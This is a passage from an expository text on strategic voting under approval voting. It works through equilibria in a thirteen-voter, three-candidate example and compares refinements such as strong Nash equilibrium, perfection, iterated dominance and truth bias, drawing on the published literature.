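In the other 235 equilibria, at least one voter could change the winner by adding or dropping a second choice, but keeps the same ballot because they would like the new winner less, rather than out of indifference. The winner still differs among these equilibria, because the *a*-supporters and *b*-supporters can combine against *c* in more than one way.

Suppose the six *c*-supporters mark only *c*. The table gives the winner for every combination of second choices among the other seven voters, with a tick for each equilibrium.

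| | No *a*-supporter adds *b* | One adds *b* | Two add *b* | Three add *b* | Four add *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No *b*-supporter adds *a* | *c* ✓ | *c* ✓ | *c* | *b* ✓ | *b* ✓ |
| One adds *a* | *c* | *c* | *c* | *b* ✓ | *b* ✓ |
| Two add *a* | *a* ✓ | *a* ✓ | *a* ✓ | *a* | *b* |
| Three add *a* | *a* ✓ | *a* ✓ | *a* ✓ | *a* ✓ | *a* |

Either group can stop *c* without help from the other. It takes two *b*-supporters to elect *a*, or three *a*-supporters to elect *b*. Both groups prefer either result to *c*, but each would like the other to compromise.

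The conflict is sharpest when two *a*-supporters have added *b* and one *b*-supporter has added *a*. Candidates *a* and *b* then have five votes each, and *c* leads with six. A *b*-supporter who has not yet marked *a* can elect *a* by doing so, but would rather wait for an *a*-supporter to elect *b* by marking *b*. The *a*-supporters have the same reason to wait, and if everyone waits, *c* wins.

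Game theorists call this kind of contest Chicken, after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each driver wants the other to swerve, and both are worst off if neither does.

It is not an equilibrium for all seven voters to mark both *a* and *b*. The two candidates tie at seven votes, and *a* wins under the alphabetical rule, but a *b*-supporter can then drop *a*, which elects *b* by seven votes to six. An *a*-supporter can reply by dropping *b*, which leaves all three candidates tied at six and elects *a* again. If a second *b*-supporter drops *a*, *b* wins a tie with *c*. The exchange stops there, because *c* would win if another *a*-supporter dropped *b*. Under a fair lottery, the *a*-supporters would also have a reason to move first, since dropping *b* would turn an even chance for *a* into a certain win.

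Jack Nagel named this problem after Aaron Burr. *The Burr dilemma in approval voting* (Nagel 2007) considers two candidates who seek the votes of the same group. They get the most votes if everyone in the group marks both. But if neither has support outside the group, the best either can then do is tie with the other, so each has a reason to ask some supporters to vote for no one else. If both do this, a third candidate may beat them. Nagel warns of a "retaliatory spiral" in which more and more members of the group vote for only one candidate, until approval voting works like plurality voting for them.

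Nagel's main case is the American presidential election of 1800, in which each elector cast two equal votes. The Republicans Thomas Jefferson and Burr received 73 votes each, and the House of Representatives had to break the tie. The Federalists John Adams and Charles Pinckney received 65 and 64, because one Federalist elector kept Adams ahead by voting for John Jay instead of Pinckney. If one Republican elector had withheld a vote from Burr in the same way, Jefferson would have become president without the House. If nine or more had done so, Burr would have finished behind Adams. Nagel attributes the tie less to miscalculation than to a tension built into approval voting.

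Smith and Smith favour range voting, in which voters give each candidate a numerical score. They accept that the dilemma is real but object to this example, because Jefferson's and Burr's supporters did not retaliate against each other and both men finished ahead of Adams. They find it more plausible that the dilemma would have done harm in Portugal's 1986 presidential election if voters had used approval voting. *Approval voting in the first four USA presidential elections 1788-1800* adds that the early American method was not quite approval voting, because electors could vote for no more than two candidates.

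The two-vote limit matters little here, since a Republican elector needed only two votes to support both Jefferson and Burr. A bigger difference is that the Republicans had meant Jefferson to be president and Burr vice-president. Their electors risked a tie, but they did not openly disagree about who should win, as the *a*-supporters and *b*-supporters do.

The severity of the problem may depend on why the majority is divided. *Divided Majority and Information Aggregation* (Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer) studies a majority divided by imperfect information, whose members must coordinate to defeat a candidate they all consider worse. *One Person Many Votes* (2008) also considers majority voters with opposed preferences, and concludes that approval voting still solves the coordination problem if there are not too many of them. In the thirteen-voter election, all seven members of the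 majority have fixed and opposed preferences between *a* and *b*, so new information would not make them agree.

### What a secondary preference can change

A secondary preference affects a voter's choice only between ballots with equally good results. It can therefore guide the indifferent voters in the 5,879 equilibria, and their next ballots may produce a different winner. It cannot directly determine which group should compromise.

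Two equilibria from the table have different winners, and both remain equilibria if voters get a small bonus for a shorter ballot or for naming only their favourite. In the first, three *a*-supporters add *b* and nobody else adds a second choice. Candidates *b* and *c* have six votes each, and *b* wins the tie. If any of the three dropped *b*, *c* would win. In the second, two *b*-supporters add *a* and nobody else adds a second choice. Candidate *a* wins a tie with *c*, and *c* would win if either of the two dropped *a*. Every voter who adds a second choice in these equilibria would get a worse winner by dropping it, and the small bonus does not make up for that.

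A secondary preference can still affect pivotal voters indirectly. In the list that elects *b*, a preference for longer ballots may lead a *c*-supporter to also approve *b*. The winner stays the same, but *b* now has seven votes, so the three *a*-supporters are no longer pivotal.

In simulated plurality elections, a tiny bonus for truthful voting removed almost all of the equilibria. In *Empirical Analysis of Plurality Election Equilibria*, Thompson, Lev and colleagues generated 1,000 elections with ten voters, five candidates and random preferences. Each election had more than a million pure equilibria, out of about 9.8 million possible lists of votes. More than 100,000 remained after the researchers excluded weakly dominated votes. With the bonus, no election had more than 30, and the median was three.

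Yet only 4.4 percent of the elections had a single possible winner. In the equilibria that remained, the only voters who abandoned their favourites were pivotal, and the bonus could not change their votes. Removing almost all the equilibria was not enough to identify the winner, because the voters who compromised could still differ from one equilibrium to another.

### The same problem under plurality voting

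Both causes of multiple equilibria also occur under other voting rules. Elkind and colleagues point out that in a plurality election with at least three voters, every candidate is the sole winner in some equilibrium, whatever the voters' preferences. In *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria*, Meir, Lev and Rosenschein (2014) call pure Nash equilibrium "effectively useless" for such elections.

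Their objection also applies to lists of votes that look reasonable. They describe an election with 100 voters in which *a* has 45 votes, *b* has 40 and *c* has 15. One of *c*'s supporters prefers *b* to *a*. It seems sensible for this voter to switch to *b*, since *c* has no real chance. But *a* would still win after a single switch, so Nash equilibrium does not require the voter to make it.

The thirteen voters can also hold a plurality election, in which each names their first or second choice and the same rule breaks ties. Of the 8,192 lists, the same number as before, 5,008 are equilibria, of which 4,581 elect *b*, 357 elect *a* and 70 elect *c*. In all 70, the *c*-supporters name *c* and the other seven voters split four to three between *a* and *b*. There are fewer equilibria than under approval voting, but still far too many for a forecast.

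Plurality voters face a coordination problem too. Durand, Macé and Núñez (2019), in *Analysis of Approval Voting in Poisson Games*, explain that if voters expect a close race between two candidates, they concentrate their votes on those two, which makes the expectation come true. This can happen with several different pairs, even if voters prefer someone else. In their model of large approval elections with three candidates, the stable equilibria also center on two candidates, and every voter approves exactly one of them. But each voter must then decide whether to approve the third as well, a choice plurality voters do not have.

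Approval voting also lacks the starting point that plurality voting offers a forecaster. There is only one plurality list, out of 8,192, in which every voter votes honestly, so a forecaster can start from it and ask which voters have a reason to deviate. Under approval voting, every ballot is sincere in all 8,192 lists, including the 6,114 equilibria.

Theories of strategic voting often assume that each voter has only one honest vote. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any rule that chooses one winner from voters' rankings, when at least three candidates can win, either lets one voter dictate the winner or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their ranking. In its usual form, the theorem does not apply directly to approval voting, where a voter can have several sincere ballots and choose among them strategically.

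*Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference* (Brams and Sanver, 2006) proposes voting methods that use both rankings and approvals. A forecaster who has only the rankings cannot narrow down the 6,114 equilibria by assuming that voters prefer honest ballots, unless the assumption also specifies which of the two honest ballots each voter prefers.

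## What stricter equilibrium concepts rule out

The thirteen-voter election has 6,114 equilibria in admissible ballots, and each candidate wins in some of them. Game theorists have proposed stricter tests that don't change voters' motives. Some tests consider what groups of voters could do together, and others consider how voters would act if other voters might make mistakes. In this election, one of these tests predicts the winner and another rules out none of the equilibria.

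### Candidates who can win with sincere ballots

The mildest restriction allows only ballots that are both sincere and admissible. To test whether a candidate *x* can still win, Brams and Sanver compare the number of voters who prefer *x* to a rival *y* with the number who rank *y* first and *x* last.

To prove that the test works, they construct the list of ballots that is best for *x*, which they call the critical strategy profile of *x*. Voters who rank *x* last mark only their favourite. Everyone else marks *x* and all the candidates they like more. A voter who prefers *x* to *y* therefore marks *x* but not *y*, and a voter who ranks *y* first and *x* last marks *y* but not *x*. All the other voters mark both or neither. The lead of *x* over *y* is

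(voters who prefer *x* to *y*) − (voters who rank *y* first and *x* last),

and no other list of sincere, admissible ballots gives *x* a larger lead. If *x* loses to *y* here, *x* cannot win with any such list.

The thirteen voters have these critical lists:

| Best list for | *a*-supporters mark | *b*-supporters mark | *c*-supporters mark | Scores of *a*, *b*, *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *a* | *a* and *b* | *c* | 7, 3, 6 |
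| *b* | *a* and *b* | *b* | *b* and *c* | 4, 13, 6 |
| *c* | *a* | *b* | *c* | 4, 3, 6 |

All three candidates pass, although *a* passes by a single vote, because seven voters prefer *a* to *c* and six rank *c* first and *a* last.

Brams and Sanver prove that the test never excludes a Condorcet winner, or a candidate who would win a plurality election or a Borda count if voters reported their true rankings. Candidate *b* was therefore certain to pass because *b* is the Condorcet winner, and *c* because *c* has the most first choices.

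### Groups that change their ballots together

A list of ballots is a strong Nash equilibrium if no group of voters, of any size, can all gain by changing their ballots together. Brams and Sanver prove that a candidate can win without a tie in such an equilibrium if and only if they are the Condorcet winner. The argument is short when a fixed order breaks ties, so that every result is a single candidate.

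Suppose *x* wins but a majority prefers *y*. If those voters all switch to marking *y* alone, *y* wins, because every other candidate can get votes only from the remaining minority. Every member of the majority gains, so the original ballots were not a strong Nash equilibrium.

Suppose *x* is the Condorcet winner and the voters cast the critical list for *x*. A group that wants to elect *y* can include only voters who prefer *y* to *x*. A majority prefers *x* to *y*, and in the critical list all of them mark *x* and leave out *y*. Since *x* keeps these votes whatever the group does, and *y* can get votes only from a minority, no group can replace *x*.

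In the thirteen-voter election, then, strong Nash equilibrium predicts that *b* wins. When *b* is winning, only *a*-supporters would rather have *a*, and only *c*-supporters would rather have *c*. So to count the lists that survive, we only need to check whether the *a*-supporters could elect *a* by all dropping *b* from their ballots, and whether the *c*-supporters could elect *c* in the same way.

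| *b*-supporters who add *a* | What keeps *b* safe from both groups | Strong Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| none or one | at least three *a*-supporters add *b* | 4 × 5 × 64 = 1,280 |
| two | at least four *c*-supporters add *b* | 3 × 16 × 22 = 1,056 |
| three | at least five *c*-supporters add *b* | 1 × 16 × 7 = 112 |

The total is 2,448, or 40 percent of the equilibria. The forecaster can now predict the winner but still not the ballots, since *b* may receive anywhere from six to thirteen votes.

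This prediction depends on voters being able to coordinate. Brams and Sanver assume that members of a group can communicate, whereas Nash assumed that players act independently. The thirteen voters need only modest coordination to eliminate the other two winners. Whenever *a* wins, the six *c*-supporters can elect *b* by all adding *b* to their ballots, which gives *b* at least nine votes. Whenever *c* wins, the three *b*-supporters can elect *a* by all adding *a*. In both cases the voters who must act together have the same ranking, as the members of one party might.

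Sometimes voters with different favourites can defeat a candidate only by cooperating. In an example from Brams and Sanver, three of seven voters rank five candidates in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*. The other four all rank *a* last, but each has a different favourite. If everyone marks only their favourite, *a* wins with three votes to one for each rival. None of the four voters can prevent this alone, even by marking all of *a*'s rivals. Candidate *a* is the Condorcet loser, and *b* is the Condorcet winner.

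If there is no Condorcet winner, there may be no strong Nash equilibrium, and then the concept gives no prediction. Suppose three voters rank the candidates *a*, *b*, *c*; *b*, *c*, *a*; and *c*, *a*, *b*. Two of the three prefer *c* to *a*, two prefer *a* to *b*, and two prefer *b* to *c*. Under a fixed tie-breaking order, whoever wins, two voters can together elect a candidate they both prefer. Laslier and Sanver regard this frequent lack of an equilibrium as the concept's main drawback for prediction.

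The theorem covers weak Condorcet winners, candidates who lose no two-way contest but may tie some. With an odd number of voters and strict rankings, a weak Condorcet winner is a Condorcet winner. With an even number, the tie-breaking rule can matter. Suppose two voters rank *a* over *b* over *c* and two rank *b* over *a* over *c*, so that both *a* and *b* are weak Condorcet winners. Under the alphabetical rule, the two *a*-supporters can always elect *a* by marking *a* alone, so *b* cannot win in a strong Nash equilibrium. Under a fair lottery, if all four voters mark only their favourites, *a* and *b* tie and neither pair of voters can improve on that result.

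### An equilibrium in which the Condorcet winner gets no votes

Lotteries cause a bigger problem in an election devised by De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier (2006), in *Approval Voting: Three Examples*. Three voters have these utilities for four candidates:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 3 |

Everyone ranks *d* second, so *d* beats each of the others by two votes to one and is the Condorcet winner. Suppose the voters mark only their favourites, so that *a*, *b* and *c* have one vote each and *d* has none. A fair lottery among these three candidates is worth (10 + 1 + 0)/3 ≈ 3.67 to every voter.

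Voter 1 can change the result in several ways:

| Ballot of voter 1 | Result | Value to voter 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | tie between *a*, *b* and *c* | 3.67 |
| *a* and *d* | tie between all four | 3.5 |
| *d* | tie between *b*, *c* and *d* | 1.33 |
| *a* and *c* | *c* wins | 1 |
| blank | tie between *b* and *c* | 0.5 |
| *a* and *b* | *b* wins | 0 |

No ballot left out of the table is worth more than 1. The other two voters face the same numbers, with the names changed. Each voter has exactly one best ballot, so this is a strict equilibrium, meaning every voter would be worse off with any other ballot.

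The voters have little reason to add marks for *d*. One extra mark only adds *d* to the tie as a fourth candidate. Two extra marks would elect *d*, but *d* is worth 3 to each voter and the three-way lottery is worth 3.67. From any list that elects *d*, the three voters can therefore all gain by moving together to marking only their favourites. No strong Nash equilibrium elects *d* under the lottery, even though *d* is the Condorcet winner. Laslier and Sanver state their theorem in a setting with fair lotteries, but their proof covers only groups that want to elect one particular candidate, and this group wants a tie.

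The three-way tie is not a strong Nash equilibrium either. If voters 1 and 3 both mark *a*, *c* and *d*, those three candidates tie with two votes each. This removes voter 2's favourite from the lottery, which is then worth about 4.67 to each of voters 1 and 3.

Adding a secondary preference cannot remove a strict equilibrium, because no voter has another ballot that gives an equally good result. The three voters would keep their one-name ballots even if they enjoyed filling in long ones. If we represent the preference by a small bonus ε, then ε must be smaller than the loss from switching to the next-best ballot, which here is 11/3 − 7/2 = 1/6. The earlier limit of 1/*m*, or 1/4 for four candidates, was low enough to keep the bonus from making up for a worse winner, but it is too high to keep the bonus from making up for a slightly worse lottery.

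The equilibrium disappears under the alphabetical rule. Candidate *a* now wins the three-way tie, and that victory is worth 10 to voter 1, 1 to voter 3 and nothing to voter 2. Voter 2 can do better by adding *c*, who then wins with two votes and is worth 1 to voter 2. A sincere ballot for *b*, *c* and *d* has the same effect. No voter can then gain by changing only their own ballot, so this is another equilibrium, in which *d* still loses.

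If voters may cast any ballot and a fixed order breaks ties, no approval election with at least two voters and at least two candidates has a strict equilibrium.

- A voter who has not marked *w* could submit a blank ballot, and *w* would still win. If their ballot is already blank, marking everyone has the same effect.
- A voter who has marked *w* and other candidates could drop the others, and *w* would still win.
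- The only possibility left is that everyone has marked *w* alone. Any voter could then add another name without changing the winner.

Some voter therefore always has another ballot that is just as good. Under the alphabetical rule, a suitable secondary preference could change at least one voter's ballot in each of the 6,114 equilibria.

### Mistakes and repeated elimination

Another way to narrow the prediction is to suppose that voters occasionally make mistakes. An equilibrium is perfect if each voter's ballot remains a best reply when everyone has a tiny chance of casting any other ballot by accident. This needs to hold for only one pattern of accidents, so a forecaster can often find one that supports a given equilibrium.

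Game theorists can also remove every weakly dominated ballot, check whether this makes other ballots weakly dominated, and repeat until there are none left to remove. An election is dominance solvable if this process leads to a single result. The reasoning is that voters avoid dominated ballots, expect others to avoid them, and adjust their own ballots accordingly. Robin Farquharson called this sophisticated voting.

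De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier compare these ideas in an election with six voters and three candidates, again with a fair lottery for ties.

| Voters | Utilities of *a*, *b*, *c* | A perfect equilibrium | Ballots left after elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3, 1, 0 | *a* | *a* |
| 3 and 4 | 0, 3, 1 | *b* and *c* | *b* |
| 5 and 6 | 0, 1, 3 | *c* | *c* |
| Scores of *a*, *b*, *c* | | 2, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |

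In the perfect equilibrium, *c* wins by two votes. To show that it is perfect, De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier assume that the most likely mistake is that voter 5 or 6 marks *a* instead of *c*. Voter 3 then benefits from having marked *c* as well as *b*, because the extra mark makes *c* tie with *a*, voter 3's last choice, which would otherwise win outright.

Elimination removes this ballot. Once all voters have discarded their inadmissible ballots, *a* has exactly two votes and *c* has at least two, so voters 3 and 4 do not need to help *c* stop *a*. Marking *c* as well never improves their result and can worsen it, by turning a three-way tie (worth 4/3 to them) into a win for *c* (worth 1), or a win for *b* (worth 3) into a tie between *b* and *c* (worth 2). Voters 5 and 6 drop *b* for the same reason, and then so do voters 1 and 2. Everyone then marks only their favourite, and all three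 candidates tie.

Candidate *b* is the Condorcet winner here and *a* is the Condorcet loser, yet each wins with probability one third. The argument depends on the strength of voters' preferences as well as their rankings. Every voter's first choice is further above their second than their second is above their last, so every voter prefers a three-way tie to a certain win for their second choice.

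The same method solves the four-candidate election in which nobody votes for *d*. Each voter starts with four admissible ballots, and elimination leaves only the bullet votes. The election has another equilibrium in admissible ballots, in which all three voters mark their favourite and *d*, and *d* wins. But according to De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier, this equilibrium is not even perfect. If another voter forgets to mark *d*, for example, voter 1 does better by leaving *d* out too, since a four-way tie is worth 3.5 to voter 1 and a win for *d* only 3. Allowing for mistakes therefore removes the equilibrium that elects *d*, the Condorcet winner, and keeps the one in which *d* gets no votes.

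Jean-François Mertens's concept of strategic stability is more demanding than perfection. It selects sets of equilibria that withstand small disturbances of the game in general, while perfection considers only one pattern of mistakes. Every game has at least one stable set, and every stable set contains equilibria that survive the elimination of dominated ballots. A strict equilibrium forms a stable set by itself. In the six-voter election, the only stable set is the three-way tie.

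### A stable equilibrium with an insincere ballot

Laslier and Sanver prove that if a voter knows exactly what ballots the others will cast, at least one of the voter's best replies is sincere. The proof does not cover mixed strategies, in which voters choose their ballots at random with certain probabilities, so it does not establish that stability guarantees sincere voting.

De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier give an example with three voters, four candidates and a fair lottery. The utilities for *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are 1000, 867, 866 and 0 for voter 1; 115, 1000, 0 and 35 for voter 2; and 0, 35, 115 and 1000 for voter 3. In the equilibrium, voter 2 always marks *b* and adds *a* with probability 3/4, while voter 3 always marks *d* and adds *c* with probability 3/4. Voter 1 marks *a* and *c* but not *b*, even though they like *b* slightly more than *c*.

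The table shows what three of voter 1's ballots are worth in each situation.

| Added by the other voters | Probability | *a* alone | *a* and *b* | *a* and *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both *a* and *c* | 9/16 | 1000 | 933.5 | 933 |
| *c* only | 3/16 | 683.3 | 867 | 866 |
| *a* only | 3/16 | 1000 | 933.5 | 1000 |
| neither | 1/16 | 622.3 | 867 | 683.3 |
| Expected value | | 917.0 | 916.9 | 917.4 |

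Voter 1 wants *a* to win but also wants a fallback in case voter 2 does not mark *a*. Candidates *b* and *c* are almost equally good fallbacks, but *b* always has a vote from voter 2, so an extra mark for *b* creates a tie whenever *a* would otherwise win. An extra mark for *c* does so only when voter 3 has also marked *c*. Approving *a*, *b* and *c* together is worth only 904.1, so the insincere ballot is the unique best reply.

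Voters 2 and 3 are willing to randomise because each is indifferent between the two ballots they use. All four of these ballots are sincere, so a bonus for casting any sincere ballot would leave the equilibrium unchanged, provided the bonus is smaller than voter 1's gain of about 0.4 from voting insincerely.

The equilibrium forms a stable set. De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier show that if the utilities change slightly, there is still an equilibrium close by in which voters use the same ballots. They also extend the example to any odd number of voters by adding pairs whose votes cancel out. But voter 1's gain is tiny compared with utilities of up to 1,000, and it depends on the other two voters randomising in the right proportions. The example shows that sincerity is not guaranteed in general, but it gives a forecaster little reason to expect insincere ballots.

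Candidate *b* is the Condorcet winner in this election, although Laslier and Sanver mistakenly name *d* in their survey. In the equilibrium, *b* wins with probability 1/64, while *c*, the Condorcet loser, wins with probability 31/64. If the same voters used plurality voting, *b* would win with certainty in the only stable set.

### When elimination settles an election

Elimination does not always give odd results. *On stable outcomes of approval, plurality, and negative plurality games* (De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and Pimienta, 2015) describes an electorate in which everyone ranks *a* first, half rank *b* second and half rank *c* second. Under plurality voting, there is a strict equilibrium in which half the voters vote for *b* and the other half vote for *c*, so *a* gets no votes. Under approval voting, every admissible ballot includes *a*, and *a* always wins.

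They also prove that, with three candidates and a fair lottery, an approval election has only finitely many equilibrium results for almost all utilities, where a result is a set of winning probabilities for the candidates. In these cases, if one order of elimination leads to a single result, no other order leads to a different one, and that result is the only stable one. With more candidates, they prove this only when at most three have a chance of winning in the result that elimination selects. A forecaster who finds an answer by elimination therefore does not need to calculate the stable sets, which is much harder.

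Elimination may still lead to an unattractive result. In another of their examples, three voters have utilities of 1, 3 and 0 for *a*, *b* and *c*, and three have utilities of 3, 0 and 2. All six prefer *a* to *c*. Elimination leaves the first group marking *b* and the second marking *a* and *c*, so the three candidates tie, and *c* is as likely to win as *a*. The second group marks *c* because a three-way lottery gives them an expected utility of 5/3, compared with 3/2 for a lottery between *a* and *b*. Under the alphabetical rule, *a* would win whenever all voters cast admissible ballots, since *a* would have at least three votes, *b* exactly three and *c* at most three.

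*Dominance solvable approval voting games* (Courtin and Núñez, 2017) relates the elimination of dominated strategies to the number of candidates who can win when voters cast admissible ballots.

| Possible winners | Does elimination settle the election? | Does the Condorcet winner win? |
|---|---|---|
| at most two | yes | yes |
| more than two, but not all | not always | not always |
| all of three or more candidates | no | no prediction |

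Breaking exact ties by lottery complicates this classification. In the six-voter election, each of the three candidates can at least tie for first place, yet elimination leaves a single list. In an earlier version of the paper, Courtin and Núñez distinguish two kinds of dominance solvability and find that only the stricter kind guarantees the election of Condorcet winners.

The thirteen voters are in the last row of the table, and elimination stops once the inadmissible ballots are removed. For instance, an *a*-supporter does better by adding *b* if this lets *b* catch up with *c*, and better by leaving *b* out if *a* and *b* would otherwise tie at six. Both situations can arise when the other twelve cast admissible ballots. The same is true for *b*-supporters and *c*-supporters, so all 8,192 lists of admissible ballots remain.

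A small change in the rankings would settle the election. If two of the three *b*-supporters ranked *c* second instead of *a*, then *a* could get at most five votes, while *c* would have at least six. Once everyone realised that *a* could not win, they would treat the election as a contest between *b* and *c*. The *a*-supporters would all approve *b* as well, none of the *c*-supporters would approve *b*, and *b* would win by seven votes to six.

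In *Scoring Rules and Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, Basteck restates Courtin and Núñez's requirement in terms of rankings. For elimination to select a single winner among three candidates, one candidate must have more first places than another has first and second places combined. Basteck assumes that voters cannot foresee which candidate a tie will favour. The thirteen voters' rankings do not meet this requirement, because *c* has the most first places, with six, while *a* has seven first and second places combined and *b* has thirteen.

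Oddly, under this requirement, moving a candidate up in one voter's ranking can undo the prediction that the candidate will win. In Basteck's example, two voters rank *a*, *b*, *c*; four rank *b*, *a*, *c*; and three rank *c*, *a*, *b*. Candidate *b* has at least four votes and *c* has exactly three, so *c* is out of the running and *a* beats *b* by five to four. Now suppose one of the four *b*-supporters moves *a* up to first place. Candidate *b* is then sure of only three votes, so *c* might tie and can't be ruled out, and the prediction that *a* will win no longer holds.

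Buenrostro, Dhillon and Vida (2013), in *Scoring rule voting games and dominance solvability*, look for conditions that are easier to check. They find that a game with three candidates is dominance solvable if enough voters agree on the best or the worst candidate. Under approval voting, this holds if more than two-thirds of voters rank the same candidate last. That candidate can then get votes from less than a third of the electorate. The other two share more than two-thirds of the first places, so at least one of them must get more votes. The contest is then between those two, and the majority's choice wins. Nine of the thirteen voters would have to agree on the worst candidate to meet this condition, but only seven rank *c* last.

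Even when eliminating dominated strategies narrows the possible outcomes in theory, voters may not reason that far. In a working paper, Buenrostro and Dhillon (2003) cite experiments on other games in which people seldom chose dominated strategies but usually stopped after one to three rounds of elimination. Dropping a hopeless candidate and then choosing between the other two takes only two rounds, but the argument that *d* gets no votes takes five as De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier present it.

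## Adding a preference for honest ballots

Repeated elimination assumes that voters reason through several rounds. A preference for honesty is much simpler to act on. When two ballots lead to equally good results, the voter casts the honest one. Game theorists call this truth bias. Under approval voting, the term can refer to two different assumptions, because a voter may have more than one honest ballot.

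Lee assumes weak truth bias, a preference for any sincere ballot over any insincere one. Strong truth bias is a preference for one particular honest ballot over every other ballot, including other sincere ones. Most research on truth bias assumes the strong version, because it deals with plurality voting, where the only honest ballot is a vote for the favourite. For a voter who ranks *a* over *b* over *c*, weak truth bias does not distinguish between marking only *a* and marking both *a* and *b*, while strong truth bias favours one of the two.

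### Why some sincere ballot is always a best reply

When a voter knows the other ballots and a fixed order breaks ties, at least one of the voter's best replies is sincere. A preference for sincere ballots therefore doesn't conflict with the wish for a good result.

Suppose the best result the voter can get is a win for *w*, achieved by a ballot that may or may not be sincere. If the voter instead approves *w* and everyone they like more, the new ballot is sincere. It gives *w* at least as many votes as before and adds none for any candidate the voter likes less. None of those candidates can therefore beat *w*, so the winner is either *w* or someone the voter likes more. Since *w* was the best available result, the winner is *w*.

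Lee proves the same result for elections with several winners by starting from the voter's shortest best reply and adding preferred candidates one at a time. A voter looking for a best reply therefore needs to check only the *m* + 1 sincere ballots, which is 11 ballots instead of 1,024 when there are ten candidates.

Laslier and Sanver prove the result for a fair lottery, where the voter may prefer a tie to any outright win. The leaders are the candidates with the most votes from the other voters, and the chasers are those one vote behind. The voter has two options.

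- **Approve at least one leader.** Only approved leaders can then win. The best result of this kind is an outright win for the voter's favourite leader, which the voter can get by approving that leader and everyone they like more.
- **Approve no leader.** All the leaders then tie with whichever chasers the voter approves. In the best such tie, every chaser worth more than the tie's average is included and every chaser worth less is left out, since otherwise adding or removing one would raise the average. If this tie is better than a win for the favourite leader, every leader is worth less than the average. The voter can then get the tie by approving everyone worth more than the average.

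Both ballots are sincere. Laslier and Sanver's proof handles the second option differently, using a method that can pick a ballot that isn't the voter's best. The method first adds to the tie every chaser worth at least as much as the average leader, then approves every candidate worth at least as much as the resulting tie. Suppose there is one leader, worth 0 to the voter, and three chasers worth 10, 4 and 1. A tie between all four is worth 3.75, so the method approves the candidates worth 10 and 4, which gives a three-way tie worth 4.67. Approving only the candidate worth 10 gives a tie worth 5. That ballot is also sincere, so the theorem still holds.

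Not everyone has to judge a tie by its average. Endriss, in *Sincerity and Manipulation under Approval Voting*, looks for weaker conditions under which a voter who knows the other ballots always has a sincere best reply. Three are enough together:

- A tie is never better than a certain win for its best member, or worse than a certain win for its worst member. Certain wins compare in the same way as the candidates themselves.
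- If the voter prefers *b* to *a*, and a tie includes *a* but not *b*, then at least one of three changes does no harm: replacing *a* with *b*, adding *b*, or removing *a*. Endriss calls this replacement.
- If the voter prefers a tie to a certain win for one of its members, removing that member does no harm. Endriss calls this deletion.

Voters meet all three conditions if they judge a tie by the average utility of its members, as in a fair lottery, by its median member, or by its best and worst members. Optimists, who look only at the best member, and pessimists, who look only at the worst, also meet them.

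Endriss also gives an example in which a voter may need to cast an insincere ballot. The voter ranks four candidates *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, and the other voters have given them 9, 10, 9 and 10 votes.

| Voter's ballot | Result |
|---|---|
| *a* | *a*, *b* and *d* tie |
| *a* and *b* | *b* wins |
| *a* and *c* | all four tie |

A voter can create the four-way tie only by approving *a* and *c* but not *b*, so a voter who likes that tie best has to vote insincerely. This never happens to a voter who averages utilities, because if adding *c* improves on the three-way tie, then *c* has a higher utility than the average of all four. The utility of *b* is higher still, so the voter would rather have *b* win outright.

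Niemi wrote that approval voting never gives voters a reason to vote insincerely, while Brams and Fishburn wrote that no voting system is sincere. Endriss attributes this apparent contradiction to different assumptions about ties. The guarantee also depends on knowing the other ballots, so it can fail when other voters randomise, as in the stable equilibrium with an insincere ballot described earlier.

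### Accepting any sincere ballot

A sincere best reply always exists, so voters with weak truth bias never have to accept a worse result to be honest. But assuming this bias does little to narrow the prediction. Each of the thirteen voters has two admissible ballots, both sincere, so all 6,114 equilibria remain, including the 11 that elect *c*, the Condorcet loser.

Weak truth bias does not replace the rule against inadmissible ballots either, because a sincere voter may still approve everyone or no one. Suppose the *c*-supporters approve only *c* and the other seven voters approve all three candidates. Then *c* has thirteen votes, and *a* and *b* have seven each. No single voter can change the winner and every ballot is sincere, even though seven voters have approved the candidate they like least.

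The assumption eliminates some unreasonable equilibria. If every voter prefers *b* to *c*, then every sincere ballot that includes *c* also includes *b*, so *c* can never get more votes than *b*. This rules out the equilibrium in Lee's example, in which three voters elect the candidate they all rank last.

Lee proves that an equilibrium with weak truth bias exists whenever there are more voters than candidates. In an election for one seat, at least two voters must then have the same favourite. In the equilibrium, those voters mark only that candidate, and everyone else submits a blank ballot. The candidate leads by at least two votes, so no voter with a blank ballot can change the winner alone, and the voters who marked the candidate already have the winner they want.

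This construction works for any candidate whom at least two voters rank first, which includes all three candidates among the thirteen voters. The *a*-supporters can elect *a* by four votes to none, the *b*-supporters can elect *b* by three to none, and the *c*-supporters can elect *c* by six to none. Lee describes the guarantee that an equilibrium exists as a form of stability, but accepts that the winner may be less reasonable than under laziness, a preference for short ballots. The guarantee is of little use to a forecaster here, because each candidate wins in some equilibrium.

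### Choosing one honest ballot for each voter

Strong truth bias can do much more. Voter *i* earns the small bonus ε for casting the honest ballot *H*ᵢ, and casts it unless another ballot gives a better result. To apply this to the thirteen voters, a forecaster has to decide which ballot counts as honest for each of them.

Suppose first that the honest ballot approves only the voter's favourite, and that voters use only admissible ballots. A voter then adds their second choice only if leaving it out would elect someone they like less.

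- When *c* wins, nobody who has added a second choice would get a worse winner by dropping it. Everyone therefore marks only their favourite, which gives one equilibrium.
- When *a* wins, votes for *b* from the *a*-supporters and *c*-supporters do nothing for them, so they drop these votes. Candidate *a* needs six votes to win a tie with *c*, so exactly two of the three *b*-supporters add *a*. If all three did, any of them could stop without changing the winner. This gives three equilibria.
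- When *b* wins, the *b*-supporters have no reason to add *a*, which leaves *a* with four votes. If *b* lost the election by one vote, *c* would win, so only *a*-supporters have a reason to add *b*. Exactly three of the four do so, which gives four equilibria.

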